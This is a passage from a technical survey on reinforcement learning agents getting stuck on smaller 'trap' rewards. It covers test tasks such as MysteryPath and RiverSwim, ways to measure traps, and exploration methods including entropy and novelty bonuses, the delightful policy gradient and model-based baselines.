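A small reward that the agent can collect again and again needs a check that it doesn't add up to more than the goal. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, give a simple one. If the agent gets ε per step for a useless activity and 1 for success, it can earn at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … from the useless activity, so the condition is

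ε / (1 − γ) < 1

MysteryPath is a grid with an invisible path from the agent's starting cell to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path changes between episodes but not within one, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember what it has found. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, γ is 0.995, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In the "distractor" version, the agent also gets ε = 0.1/128, or about 0.00078, whenever it re-enters a tile it already knows. The ratio ε/(1 − γ) is therefore 0.00078 / 0.005 ≈ 0.156, well below 1.

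The condition can also be understood one step at a time. Delaying a reward of 1 by one step lowers its discounted value by 1 − γ, here 0.005, more than six times what the agent can gain from the distractor in that step.

As written, however, the condition compares the distractor with an immediate success. For a goal n steps away, the right-hand side should be γⁿ⁻¹. This makes no difference on MysteryPath, where success is still worth 0.53 on the last step. It would matter with the corridor's γ of 0.95, because a reward of 1 at a distance of 40 steps is then worth 0.135. A distractor worth 0.156 in total would meet the condition even though it is worth more than the goal.

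Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents with PPO and five kinds of neural memory, with 10 runs of 20 million steps for each. These are the success rates without any exploration bonus:

| Reward on MysteryPath | Success rate across the five memory types |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.14–0.20 |
| The same, plus the distractor | 0.02–0.07 |
| The same as the first, minus 1/128 per step off the path | 0.00 |
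| The same as the first, plus 0.1 per step of progress along the path | 0.26–0.75 |

A distractor worth less than a sixth of the goal removed most of the agents' success. Frequent rewards hurt when they are given for something that doesn't help the agent reach the goal, but they aren't harmful in themselves, as the last row shows.

The penalty had an even stronger effect. Even a very good agent will sometimes step off the path and incur it, because the path is invisible. Malegaonkar and colleagues call the penalty avoidable because an agent that stays on the path never incurs it, but that is true only of an agent that already knows the path. Exploring was still clearly worthwhile. The best agents that learned this version, with the help of an exploration bonus, left the path about 7 times per episode, which reduced their reward by 0.055, and they reached the goal in roughly 60% of episodes.

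Without the bonus, the agents learned to stay on known safe tiles until time ran out, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. Their policies were still quite random within the safe area, but as on the ladder, they had stopped visiting the states where they could have learned something. Their return was zero, so this isn't strictly a trap either.

The same manipulations had much less effect on a second task, MemoryS13, in which the agent has to look at an object, walk down a corridor and pick the matching object at a junction. Three of the memory types scored about 0.50, the level of guessing, whether or not the task included a penalty or a distractor. The other two dropped moderately, at most from 0.86 to 0.74. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the lack of a collapse to the agent having no penalty-free state to remain in. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent has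 a penalty-free action that it can repeat indefinitely. It may matter more that guessing at the junction already brings the reward half the time, so walking there is worth the small penalty even for an untrained agent.

### Established trap tasks

RiverSwim is a classic exploration test with six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always works and brings a small reward at the left end. Swimming right, against the current, often fails but brings a much larger reward at the right end. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) builds a chain and a four-room grid, each with and without a "distractor" state that gives a small reward. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) introduces AppleDistractions, a first-person 3D maze. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) tests learning agents on DeceptiCoins,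 a small arcade game with a short path and a long one.

| Task | Smaller reward | Larger reward | What makes the larger reward hard to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 5 | 10,000 | The current pushes the agent back |
| Chain | 0.01 | 1 | 21 steps to the right within a limit of 40 |
| Room | 0.01 | 1 | The agent has to find the right room |
| AppleDistractions | 0.05 per apple | 1 | Several sections with dead ends |
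| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2 points | 4 points | A longer way, and the first choice is final |

The smaller reward ranges from one two-thousandth to half of the larger one. It can be a trap even when it is much smaller than the larger one, because at first the learner can only compare it with what it has found elsewhere, which is usually nothing.

On Devidze's chain, 5% of moves fail. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 0.82 from the start if no moves fail. An agent that collected 0.01 on all 40 steps would get less than 0.4, so the goal is the better outcome, but a random walk reaches it only about once in 1,500 episodes. Devidze used these tasks to compare methods in which the agent designs extra rewards for itself. With the distractor present, three such methods could fail on the chain or settle on a worse policy.

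A third task of Devidze's shows that a trap needn't be physically closer than the goal. The agent moves along a line and has to pick up the one correct key out of 10 at the left end, then reach the goal area at the right end. In the version with a distractor, reaching the goal area without the correct key gives a reward of 0.01. The trap and the goal are in the same place, but the agent has to learn less to reach the trap. The same three methods did worse here than REINFORCE with no additional rewards, and Devidze suggests that the rewards these methods had learned pushed the agent further towards the distractor.

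In AppleDistractions, the agent starts between two corridors, one containing apples and the other a single large reward at its far end. Without discounting, going for the large reward is best unless the agent can collect 20 or more apples in the 1,350 steps of an episode. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their agents got stuck on the apples in at least some runs, including agents that received a bonus for exploring. Only an agent with a separate policy for exploration learned to reach the large reward in every run.

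In DeceptiCoins, the agent can't go back once it has entered one of the two paths, but the episode continues to the exit, so the trap is neither terminal nor repeatable. Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents with A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value function as its baseline, on three levels that present the same choice on increasingly large maps. The agents scored 5.0 on the smallest level, 3.79 on the middle one and 2.0 on the largest. They also tested six planning programs, which had an exact model of the game but only 40 milliseconds per move. The best program scored 5.0, 4.0 and 4.0. The other five scored 2.0 or less on the largest level, evidently because they didn't have time to search as far as the better reward.

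In Flower, another game from the same study, the trap is collecting seeds too early. Seeds are worth nothing at first and grow into flowers worth 10 points, but collecting one stops its growth. As the A2C agent learned to go around the garden faster, its score fell because it no longer gave the flowers time to grow. It finally averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planner.

Combination locks are the hardest of these designs for a learner that explores at random. In each state only one action leads on, and any other action leads to a dead end. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use essentially this structure for a worst-case theorem. If there are A actions and only one sequence of T actions leads to the reward, an algorithm may need

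T × (Aᵀ / 2 − 1)

steps for an even chance of finding it. With four actions and a lock of length 10, this is about 5.2 million steps. Such a lock is merely a task with a rare reward. Designers can turn it into a trap by adding misleading intermediate rewards, for example 0.1 for any wrong action. A random first move then brings the small reward three times out of four, while a random sequence of moves opens the lock about once in a million attempts.

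### Counting where runs end

The most direct measure of a trap's pull is the share of training runs that end in it. This share estimates the size of the trap's basin, the set of starting policies from which learning leads to the trap. The estimate holds only for the learner tested and the way the experimenters chose its starting policies.

A study should report the share of runs that end at the trap separately from the share that end at the goal, because some runs end at neither. For example, the success rates of 0.02 to 0.07 on MysteryPath show that few agents reached the goal, but not how many of the others were collecting the distractor and how many were just lost.

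Averages over runs can also mislead. On MemoryS13, a run typically ended either at 0.50 or close to 1, so an average of 0.76 describes hardly any run. Having few runs is another problem. Zhang and colleagues had only three per agent, and a learner that gets trapped half the time still has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three.

Some studies infer the outcome from the return. In the wall task, Pacchiano and colleagues took a return above −800 to mean that a simple point-like agent had avoided the wall, and used −5,000 for a four-legged robot. This works if each outcome has its own range of returns. But with one of the methods they tested, the robot didn't learn to walk forward, so a low return alone wouldn't show whether it was stuck at the wall or had never reached it.

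### Testing every starting cell

One can also measure a trap's pull by starting a trained agent in each cell of a maze and recording where it ends up. Jarboui and Akakzia did this in two mazes with rewards of 0.8 and 1. An agent trained with soft actor-critic went to the smaller reward from more cells than an agent trained with their method.

This measure shows how far a trap's influence extends, but it should be compared with the best choice from each cell. With γ = 0.99, the reward of 1 is better than the reward of 0.8 only if it is at most 22 steps further away. In the 2,000-state corridor, agents with a low γ reached the larger reward from about half the states. Under their discount, the nearer reward was the better choice, so the remaining states should not be counted as a 50% failure rate.

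The share of cells can also overstate an agent's success. Suppose that in the corridor with rewards of 100 and 1,000, an agent always takes the action with the higher value under the random policy. It then goes left from the 17 cells nearest the trap and right from the other 24, although the goal is the best choice from all 41. By this measure the agent succeeds in 59% of cells, but actual episodes start two steps from the trap, so it never reaches the goal in them.

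### Escape time

Escape time is the number of updates or steps that a learner near the trap needs before it settles on the goal. Mei and Osband, for example, count the updates until the best action's preference overtakes the mediocre one's. With sampled learning, it's easier to record when the agent first reaches the goal, but a single lucky visit doesn't mean it has learned to return.

Runs that never escape the trap make it hard to average escape times. Leaving them out makes the learner look faster than it is, and counting them at the length of the experiment makes the average depend on when the experiment stopped. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting the steps an algorithm needs to have at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. One can estimate this number by the median over runs, which is well defined as long as more than half the runs succeed.

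Escape times also depend as much on the learner as on the task. Devidze proved that on a chain with n cells to the right of the start, a simplified learner without extra rewards needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps on average to learn the best policy, or 524,288 steps for n = 20. If the same chain had 40 cells to the left of the start and no time limit, an undirected random walk would leave it after 861 steps on average, with a 41 in 62 chance of leaving at the goal's end. Most of the delay in the theorem must therefore come from how the simplified learner behaves. The chain in the theorem also has no distractor reward, so the result concerns how hard it is to find a rare reward, not the pull of a trap.

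### Comparing estimated and true gradients

When a task is small enough to calculate the true gradient exactly, researchers can compare its direction with that of the learner's sampled gradient. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A low value suggests that the learner has too few samples or that its samples miss important states.

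A learner can have a high cosine and still not be heading for the goal. In the corridor, the true gradient at the start favors going left, so a perfect estimate leads towards the trap. Mei and Osband's learner was slow to escape even with exact gradients. The cosine also ignores the gradient's length, so on Agarwal and colleagues' long chain an estimate could have exactly the right direction and still be too small to matter.

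### Comparing returns with the exact optimum

To compare an agent exactly with the best policy, researchers need a complete table of the task's states, actions and rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables for 155 tasks from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 based on the Procgen collection of games, and 33 grid worlds. The largest tasks have tens of millions of states. All 155 tasks are deterministic, and they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases to keep the tables manageable.

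PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps on 95 of the 155 tasks. On the other 60, it may have got stuck on a smaller reward, found no reward at all, or needed more training, and only the first is a trap. The size of the shortfall doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. An agent in the corridor's trap gets 95 out of a possible 135, or 70% of the best return, which might pass for a decent result on a benchmark.

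### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the tables to look, before any training, for properties that make a task easy or hard, and they found a simple one. On 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent acts optimally by always picking the action that would have the highest expected return if all later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of these tasks (77%), compared with 15 of the 51 tasks without this property (29%).

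The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks that need some planning. It is based on an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions m times, continuing each time with random actions. The algorithm then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and repeats the procedure at the next step. The effective horizon combines the values of k and m that the algorithm needs to find the best policy. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon, not with the length of the episode, and on most of the 155 tasks the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

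The trap in the corridor forces the algorithm to plan further ahead. With k = 1, the algorithm compares a value of 72 for going left with 38 for going right, and makes the wrong choice. After 38 planned steps to the right, the goal is still two steps away, and random moves from there often reach it too late, so the sequence is worth 79, less than the trap's 95. Going right comes out ahead only with 39 planned steps, when it is worth 103. The algorithm therefore has to plan all but one of the 40 steps, which means trying 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, sequences. Increasing m doesn't help, because a more accurate average is still higher for the trap.

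If we remove the reward of 100, the random policy's values favor going right from the start. A depth of k = 1 is then enough, although m has to be very large because so few random walks reach the goal soon enough to count. The effective horizon combines depth and repetitions into one number, so a high value doesn't show whether a task is hard because of a trap, which requires greater depth, or a rare reward, which requires more repetitions.

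Laidlaw and colleagues found that bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and of DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, more closely than earlier bounds did. Because the effective horizon depends on both the reward and the policy that generates random moves, it could also predict how an altered reward or a pre-trained starting policy would affect learning. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the approach to tasks with random transitions. The predictions are far from perfect. PPO failed on 24 tasks where acting on the random policy's values would have been optimal. The effective horizon also describes a task and a starting policy, so it doesn't show whether a particular run is in a trap.

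## Leaving a trap without a model

To tell whether a model helped a learner leave a trap, researchers need to know how far the learner would have got without it. Plain policy gradient is a weak baseline because several simple changes to the reward or the update already make traps easier to leave. In a fair comparison, the unguided learner uses a well-tuned version of one of these methods and trains for the same number of steps as the guided learner.

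### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its policy random. Entropy measures this randomness:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A policy's entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The learner adds α times the entropy to its reward at each step, where the designer chooses the weight α.

In a bandit, the policy that maximizes the sum of reward and bonus picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and α = 0.1, the learner ends up picking the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. It can't get stuck on the second-best action, but its average reward is 0.973 instead of 1. Lowering α to 0.01 nearly eliminates this loss, but also removes most of the bonus's help in escaping the trap.

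The same trade-off appears in tasks with many steps. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) studies a car in a valley with two floors. The car starts on the higher floor and gets more reward the lower it is, so the best policy drives it over the hill to the lower floor. The policy has only two parameters, and its return has two peaks, at 71.8 and 62.2. Gradient ascent that starts on the slope of the lower peak climbs to that peak instead of the higher one.

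With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, both peaks remain. A weight of 0.5 removes the trap and leaves one peak, but the policy at that peak has a return of 64.1. That is a loss of about 80% of the goal's advantage in return over the trap.

Rewarding the car for spreading its time evenly over positions worked much better than rewarding it for varying its actions. With a weight of 0.1, this bonus left a single peak with a return of 71.7. However, the bonus requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each position. Bolland and colleagues made this estimate by simulating every parameter setting separately, which they say would not scale to complex problems.

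A bonus can help even if the return has only one peak. In a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward at the right end, a policy that mostly walks left almost never reaches the reward in a batch of eight trials. When none of the trials reaches it, the estimated gradient is zero, but a bonus still gives the learner a direction to move in.

But an entropy bonus can also turn the worse outcome into the optimum. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example with two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent gets 1 if its second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state it always gets −1. (Adding 2 to all final rewards would make the bad state a trap in the strict sense without changing the comparison.)

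The best policy goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. But it has to be precise there, so it earns little entropy, while in the bad state it can act at random. Leaving out the discount, which is close to 1, the two states are worth about

good: 1 + α ln 0.2  bad: −1 + α ln 2

With α = 1, the good state is worth −0.61 and the bad state −0.31. The good state is worth more only when α is below about 0.87. Soft actor-critic, which maximizes reward plus entropy, learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. More training would not have helped soft actor-critic, because it had already found the optimum of its objective.

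Zhang and colleagues also proved that one can add states to any task with continuous actions so that the entropy bonus favors an arbitrary policy in a chosen state, while the best policy under the reward alone stays the same. The proof doesn't establish how common such tasks are, but they did find a realistic case. Soft actor-critic learned to follow a path with a simplified model of a quadrotor drone, but with realistic dynamics it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

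### Why random moves rarely reach a distant goal

An entropy bonus makes individual actions random, but reaching a distant goal takes a long run of consistent ones. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) illustrates this with an N by N grid. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. It reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the chest contains either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1.

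An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability 1/2ᴺ per episode. For N = 50, it needs about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. An agent that moves right whenever it knows which action does so, and otherwise tries an action to find out, needs at most 50 episodes. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) calls this "deep exploration", meaning exploration directed over several steps. An agent can explore this way without a special rule for each task by drawing a random value function at the start of each episode, from among those that fit the data so far, and following it until the episode ends.

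A single wrong move rules out the chest, which makes the grid especially hard. In a corridor the agent can turn around, but a reward near the start can make the search take exponentially long there too. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, analyse an agent that starts at a small reward, with a larger one d steps away that it doesn't know about. With probability ε it moves at random, and otherwise it heads for the best reward it has found. Their formula gives these average times to find the larger reward:

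| Share of random moves | 10 steps away | 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 400 |
| 90% | 222 | 2,517 |
| 50% | 118,076 | 7.0 billion |

The number of steps a purely random walk needs to reach the larger reward grows only with the square of the distance. If the agent sometimes returns to the near reward, that number grows exponentially with the distance. More randomness shortens the search, but the agent keeps wandering away from the larger reward at the same rate after finding it.

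Wolfe and Plotkin asked which fixed exploration rate ε gives the highest discounted return when the near reward gives 1 per step and the far one gives R per step. For small R the best rate is exactly zero, but when R passes a critical value, the best rate jumps to a clearly positive number. The jump occurs because the return, plotted against ε, has one peak at zero and usually a second at a larger ε, which becomes the higher of the two at the critical value. A little exploration is worse than none, because it gives up some of the near reward and almost never finds the far one.

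Their approximation for the critical value is

R* ≈ 2d / ln(T / d²)

where T = 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. With T = 5,000, the critical value is about 5 at a distance of 10 and about 16 at a distance of 20. Yet at a distance of 10, an agent that knew the way would gain by going there as soon as R exceeded about 1.002. So for any R between 1.002 and about 5, the far reward is the goal by the definition used here, but an agent with a fixed exploration rate does best by never looking for it. The difference between the two thresholds is the price of not knowing where to go.

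This result applies to a simple value-based learner, not to policy gradient, and it assumes that ε never changes. An agent that explored first and stopped after the discovery would do better. But anyone who tunes a fixed ε in small steps, starting from zero, will see the return fall and may wrongly conclude that exploration doesn't help.

### Novelty bonuses

Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations rather than for acting unpredictably. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two such bonuses on MysteryPath, the grid with an invisible path. All their agents already had a small entropy bonus (weight 0.008), which had not stopped the distractor or the penalty from trapping them.

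The first method, E3B, comes from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022). It converts each observation o into a list of features φ(o) and compares them with the features of everything the agent has seen so far in the episode:

bₜ = φ(oₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(oₜ), with C = Σ φ(oᵢ) φ(oᵢ)ᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the earlier observations in the episode, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. If each cell of a grid had its own feature, the bonus for a cell visited n times before would be 1/(n + c). With c = 0.1, the first visit gives a bonus of 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. E3B extends this counting to observations that never repeat exactly. Its features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next, so the features capture mainly what the agent can influence.

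NovelD, the second method, uses a measure w(o) of how unfamiliar an observation is over the whole of training:

bₜ = max(w(oₜ₊₁) − αw(oₜ), 0) if this is the first visit to oₜ₊₁ in the episode, otherwise 0

Here α is a fixed factor, unrelated to the entropy weight. The agent earns this bonus when it moves from familiar to unfamiliar states, and can't collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

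These are the success rates on the two versions of MysteryPath that had stopped the agents. The first five rows are for networks with different kinds of memory, and the last is for one without memory.

| Network | Distractor, no bonus | E3B | NovelD | Penalty, no bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
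| Mamba-2 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| GRU | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| No memory | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With either bonus, the agents with memory did about as well as they did with the same bonus on the plain version, which has no distractor or penalty. RetNet with E3B reached 0.56 on the plain version.

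The bonuses worked by getting the agents to the goal early. Malegaonkar and colleagues list when the first success came for 12 runs with a bonus under the penalty, and in all 12 it came within 10,000 steps. Under the same penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal. The bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty at every step. E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet they worked about equally well for the strongest networks. However, NovelD concentrates its bonus on a few first visits, so if 0.3 is an average over all steps, some single bonuses may well have exceeded the penalty.

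Finding the path doesn't help an agent that can't remember it. The GRU agent with E3B left the path about 14 times per episode, twice as often as GatedDeltaNet, but reached the goal far less often. The agent without memory fell from 0.06 to 0.00 on the plain version. Memory was less of a limitation on MemoryS13, where the agent has to remember only one object, and E3B raised the scores of the three networks that had been guessing from about 0.50 to over 0.90.

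When agents already received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, adding E3B mostly lowered success rates. RetNet's fell from 0.75 to 0.61, Mamba-2's from 0.44 to 0.31, GRU's from 0.31 to 0.18 and LSTM's from 0.26 to 0.18, while GatedDeltaNet's hardly changed. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 0.67 to 0.82. Both bonuses can change which policy is best, so an agent that maximizes the task reward plus a bonus is not guaranteed to do well on the task.

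The weight of the bonus must also be chosen carefully. Malegaonkar and colleagues used 0.03. At 0.1, the two networks they tried had a success rate of zero after 5 million steps, though they ran each only once. Weights in earlier work on the two methods range from 0.000003 to 100, partly because researchers scale the bonuses differently, so a weight from one study is little help in choosing one for another.

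### Archives and Go-Explore

Methods similar to novelty bonuses appeared earlier in evolutionary search. Novelty search, which solved Lehman and Stanley's maze, typically scores a candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviors in an archive. MAP-Elites, a later method, sorts candidates by type of behavior and keeps the best of each type. A candidate that does poorly now but differs from the rest can therefore survive and lead to better ones. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) notes that such methods typically need many evaluations, which makes them a poor choice when each trial takes substantial resources.

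Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied the archive to reinforcement learning. It stores the places the agent has reached, returns the agent to one of them and only then starts exploring. The times in the corridor grew exponentially because the agent had to get past the near reward again at every attempt, and returning to a stored place avoids this. The simplest version returns the agent by restoring a saved simulator state, which isn't possible in the real world.

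### The delightful policy gradient

Wider exploration doesn't help a learner that already tries the best action but reinforces it too slowly. Softmax policies can have this problem even with exact gradients, because worse actions make a mediocre one look better than average. Mei and Osband remove this effect by changing the update rather than the reward.

Their method, the delightful policy gradient, multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a gate between 0 and 1:

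w(a) = σ(A(a) × (−log π(a)) / η)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The factor −log π(a) is the action's surprisal, which is large for rare actions, and its product with the advantage is the "delight". The gate is near 1 for a rare action that turns out well and near 0 for one that turns out badly. Lowering the temperature η makes this distinction sharper. As η approaches zero, the gate keeps every action with a positive advantage and drops every action with a negative one.

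Dropping bad actions helps because of how softmax redistributes probability. When an ordinary update makes an action less likely, the other preferences rise in proportion to their current probabilities. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%, nearly all the benefit of punishing the worst action therefore goes to the mediocre one. With the gate, the preferences grow at these rates:

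| Reward | Ordinary gradient | Gate with η = 1 | Gate as η approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.0367 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | −0.0381 | −0.0043 | −0.0019 |

With η = 1, the mediocre action's preference still grows about 5 times as fast as the best action's, instead of 26 times. In the limit, the best action's preference grows faster. Mei and Osband show that surprisal is essential at any fixed temperature. A gate based on the advantage alone would give bad actions the same weight no matter how rare they became.

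For the limiting version, they prove a bound on the time the learner needs to make the best action as likely as the mediocre one, or at least to leave the neighborhood of the trap:

(4K / (Δ ε₀)) × log(π₀(mediocre) / π₀(best))

K is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the mediocre one, and ε₀ is the probability that the initial policy gives to all actions other than the mediocre one. The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas ordinary policy gradient may take exponential time.

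The bound is worse than its logarithm suggests, because the theorem also requires the best action to have at least a fraction 1/K of ε₀. A policy deeper in the trap therefore has a smaller ε₀, and the bound also grows in proportion to 1/ε₀. With three actions, Δ = 0.1 and a best action that has exactly a third of ε₀, reducing ε₀ from 6% to 0.6% raises the bound from about 7,700 to about 124,000. The escape is still much faster than the worst case for ordinary policy gradient.

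The proofs assume a separate preference for every action in every state, and Mei and Osband give a small example in which the method fails without this assumption. The agent is in one of two states with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking one action in both. That action earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, while the alternative always earns 0. The average reward is −45p, so the agent should never take the action, and ordinary policy gradient learns this.

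In the limit, the gated update drops the loss of 100 because the action that incurs it has a negative advantage. The update is then proportional to 1 − 11p, so learning settles at p = 1/11, with an average reward of about −4.1. With η = 1, it settles near p = 0.116, which is slightly worse. The gate discards evidence that rare actions are bad, and here that evidence should have determined what was learned.

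This needn't happen in practice. Mei and Osband trained a neural network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for up to 10,000 steps, and then retrained it with rewards for correct answers. After 10,000 steps of retraining with ordinary policy gradient, the error was higher the longer the wrong training had lasted. With the gated update, the length of the wrong training made little difference. But each image is a single-step task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method helps an agent reach a distant reward. The convergence proof for tasks with many steps assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state with at least some minimum probability.

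### What a wider search leaves open

The gated update and the novelty bonuses address different failures. The gated update helps a learner that samples the better action but reinforces it too little. It does little on the ladder or on MysteryPath with the penalty, where the agent stops visiting the states that matter. Novelty bonuses bring the agent back to those states, but it still has to remember what it finds and learn from it. Entropy bonuses can partly address both failures, at the risk of changing which policy is best.

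None of these methods shows the learner where the goal is, and this matters more when there are more places to search. In the combination lock with 10 steps and four actions, a learner that can recognize the dead ends and records what it has tried opens the lock within 31 episodes. If every sequence of actions instead led to a different place, there would be about a million endings, all equally novel. The learner would have to try half of them on average, unless it had some information about which way to go.

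## A simplified model's values as the baseline

A baseline between the trap's reward and the goal's would help keep a learner from committing to the trap, but a learner that has never seen the goal can't easily choose that baseline. A rough model of the task may be enough to estimate the goal's value.

In *MBB*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on simulated robots. Their method, Model-Based Baseline, uses a simplified model of the robot only to compute the baseline. The robot still learns by trial and error in a more detailed simulator.

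### From a simple model to a baseline

The robots' full state includes readings from a laser that measures the distance to obstacles, and it's hard to predict how these readings change as the robot moves. The simple model leaves them out. For a car, it keeps only the position (x, y) and the heading θ, which change at the rates

dx/dt = v cos θ  dy/dt = v sin θ  dθ/dt = ω

where the speed v and the turn rate ω are the controls. The second robot is a quadrotor drone that flies in a vertical plane. Its simple model has six variables, namely two coordinates, the tilt, and the rate at which each of these changes. The full state adds eight laser readings.

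*Efficient, Interpretable Robot Learning via Control-Theoretic Approaches* (Lyu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives two conditions for choosing a simplified model. The model's variables must be part of the full state, and the task's reward must be expressible in terms of those variables. Tasks that give rewards only in a few regions of space usually meet the second condition.

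Lyu and colleagues then solved the simple model in two ways. The first, value iteration, divides the model's states into a grid and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Once the values stop changing, they are the optimal values for the simple model, apart from errors due to the grid.

Model predictive control (MPC) plans one path at a time. For each of many starting states, an optimizer searches for controls that bring the robot close to the goal with little effort while keeping a safe distance from the obstacles. MPC planned 80 steps (4 seconds) ahead for the car and 140 steps (7 seconds) ahead for the quadrotor. Because MPC minimizes distance and effort instead of maximizing the task's reward, Lyu and colleagues scored the paths afterwards, defining the value of a state as the discounted sum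 of the task's rewards from there to the end of the path.

They then matched the states of the simple model with full states from the detailed simulator, including the laser readings, and trained a neural network to predict the value from the full state. Call this network Vᴹ. PPO normally starts with a randomly initialized value network and keeps fitting it to the returns of the current policy. Model-Based Baseline uses Vᴹ instead, so the weight of an action in the update is

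Gₜ − Vᴹ(sₜ)

Finally, the learner needs a rule for when to change Vᴹ. If it refitted Vᴹ after every batch, the values would soon fall to the returns of the untrained policy, and the information from the model would be lost. Lyu and colleagues therefore refitted Vᴹ only when the average return in a batch was at least as high as the average Vᴹ predicted for the starting states. For example, if Vᴹ predicts 600 and the learner gets 109, Vᴹ stays the same. They tested four versions of the method, combining value iteration or MPC with a baseline that either followed this rule or never changed.

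### The car and the quadrotor

Both robots had to get past fixed obstacles to a goal area. Reaching it gave a reward of 1,000, a collision gave −400, and everything else gave zero. Without discounting, and if every attempt ends either at the goal or in a collision, setting out is worthwhile only if more than 400/1,400 of attempts, or about 29%, succeed. A robot early in training therefore gets the best return by staying where it is safe, as on MysteryPath with a penalty for leaving the path. Staying put returns zero, so this is not yet a trap in the strict sense.

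Ordinary PPO made no visible progress on either task in 300,000 samples (time steps). The car learned to stay around the same area, and the quadrotor kept failing in the upper left of its space. With the model's values as the baseline, PPO reached a success rate above 85% within the same number of samples. The car results are averages over 10 runs.

Preparing the baseline also took samples and computing time:

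| Robot | How the model was solved | Samples | Share of total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Value iteration | 10,000 | 5.5% |
| Quadrotor | MPC | 50,000 | 29.2% |

Lyu and colleagues included these samples in the guided learner's total for the comparison. Value iteration worked better than MPC on both robots, probably because it covers every state of the simple model, while MPC produces a limited set of paths that may be only locally optimal. On the car, letting the baseline change helped the MPC version most. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a fixed baseline keeps the policy from getting stuck early but can limit improvement later.

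They also compared Model-Based Baseline with ME-TRPO, which trains several neural networks to predict the environment and then improves the policy on their predictions. ME-TRPO did not learn to reach the goal with the car, and it struggled with the quadrotor, apparently because the laser readings were too hard to predict. This supports leaving the readings out of the simple model. But the comparison is uneven, because the simple model already contained the positions of the obstacles and the goal, whereas ME-TRPO had to learn about them from experience. Part of Model-Based Baseline's advantage may therefore come from being given those positions.

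### Trap-Goal

Lyu and colleagues built a quadrotor task called Trap-Goal to test whether the baseline helps against a competing reward. As before, the goal area gives a reward of 1,000 and a collision gives −400, but this task adds a trap area that gives 100.

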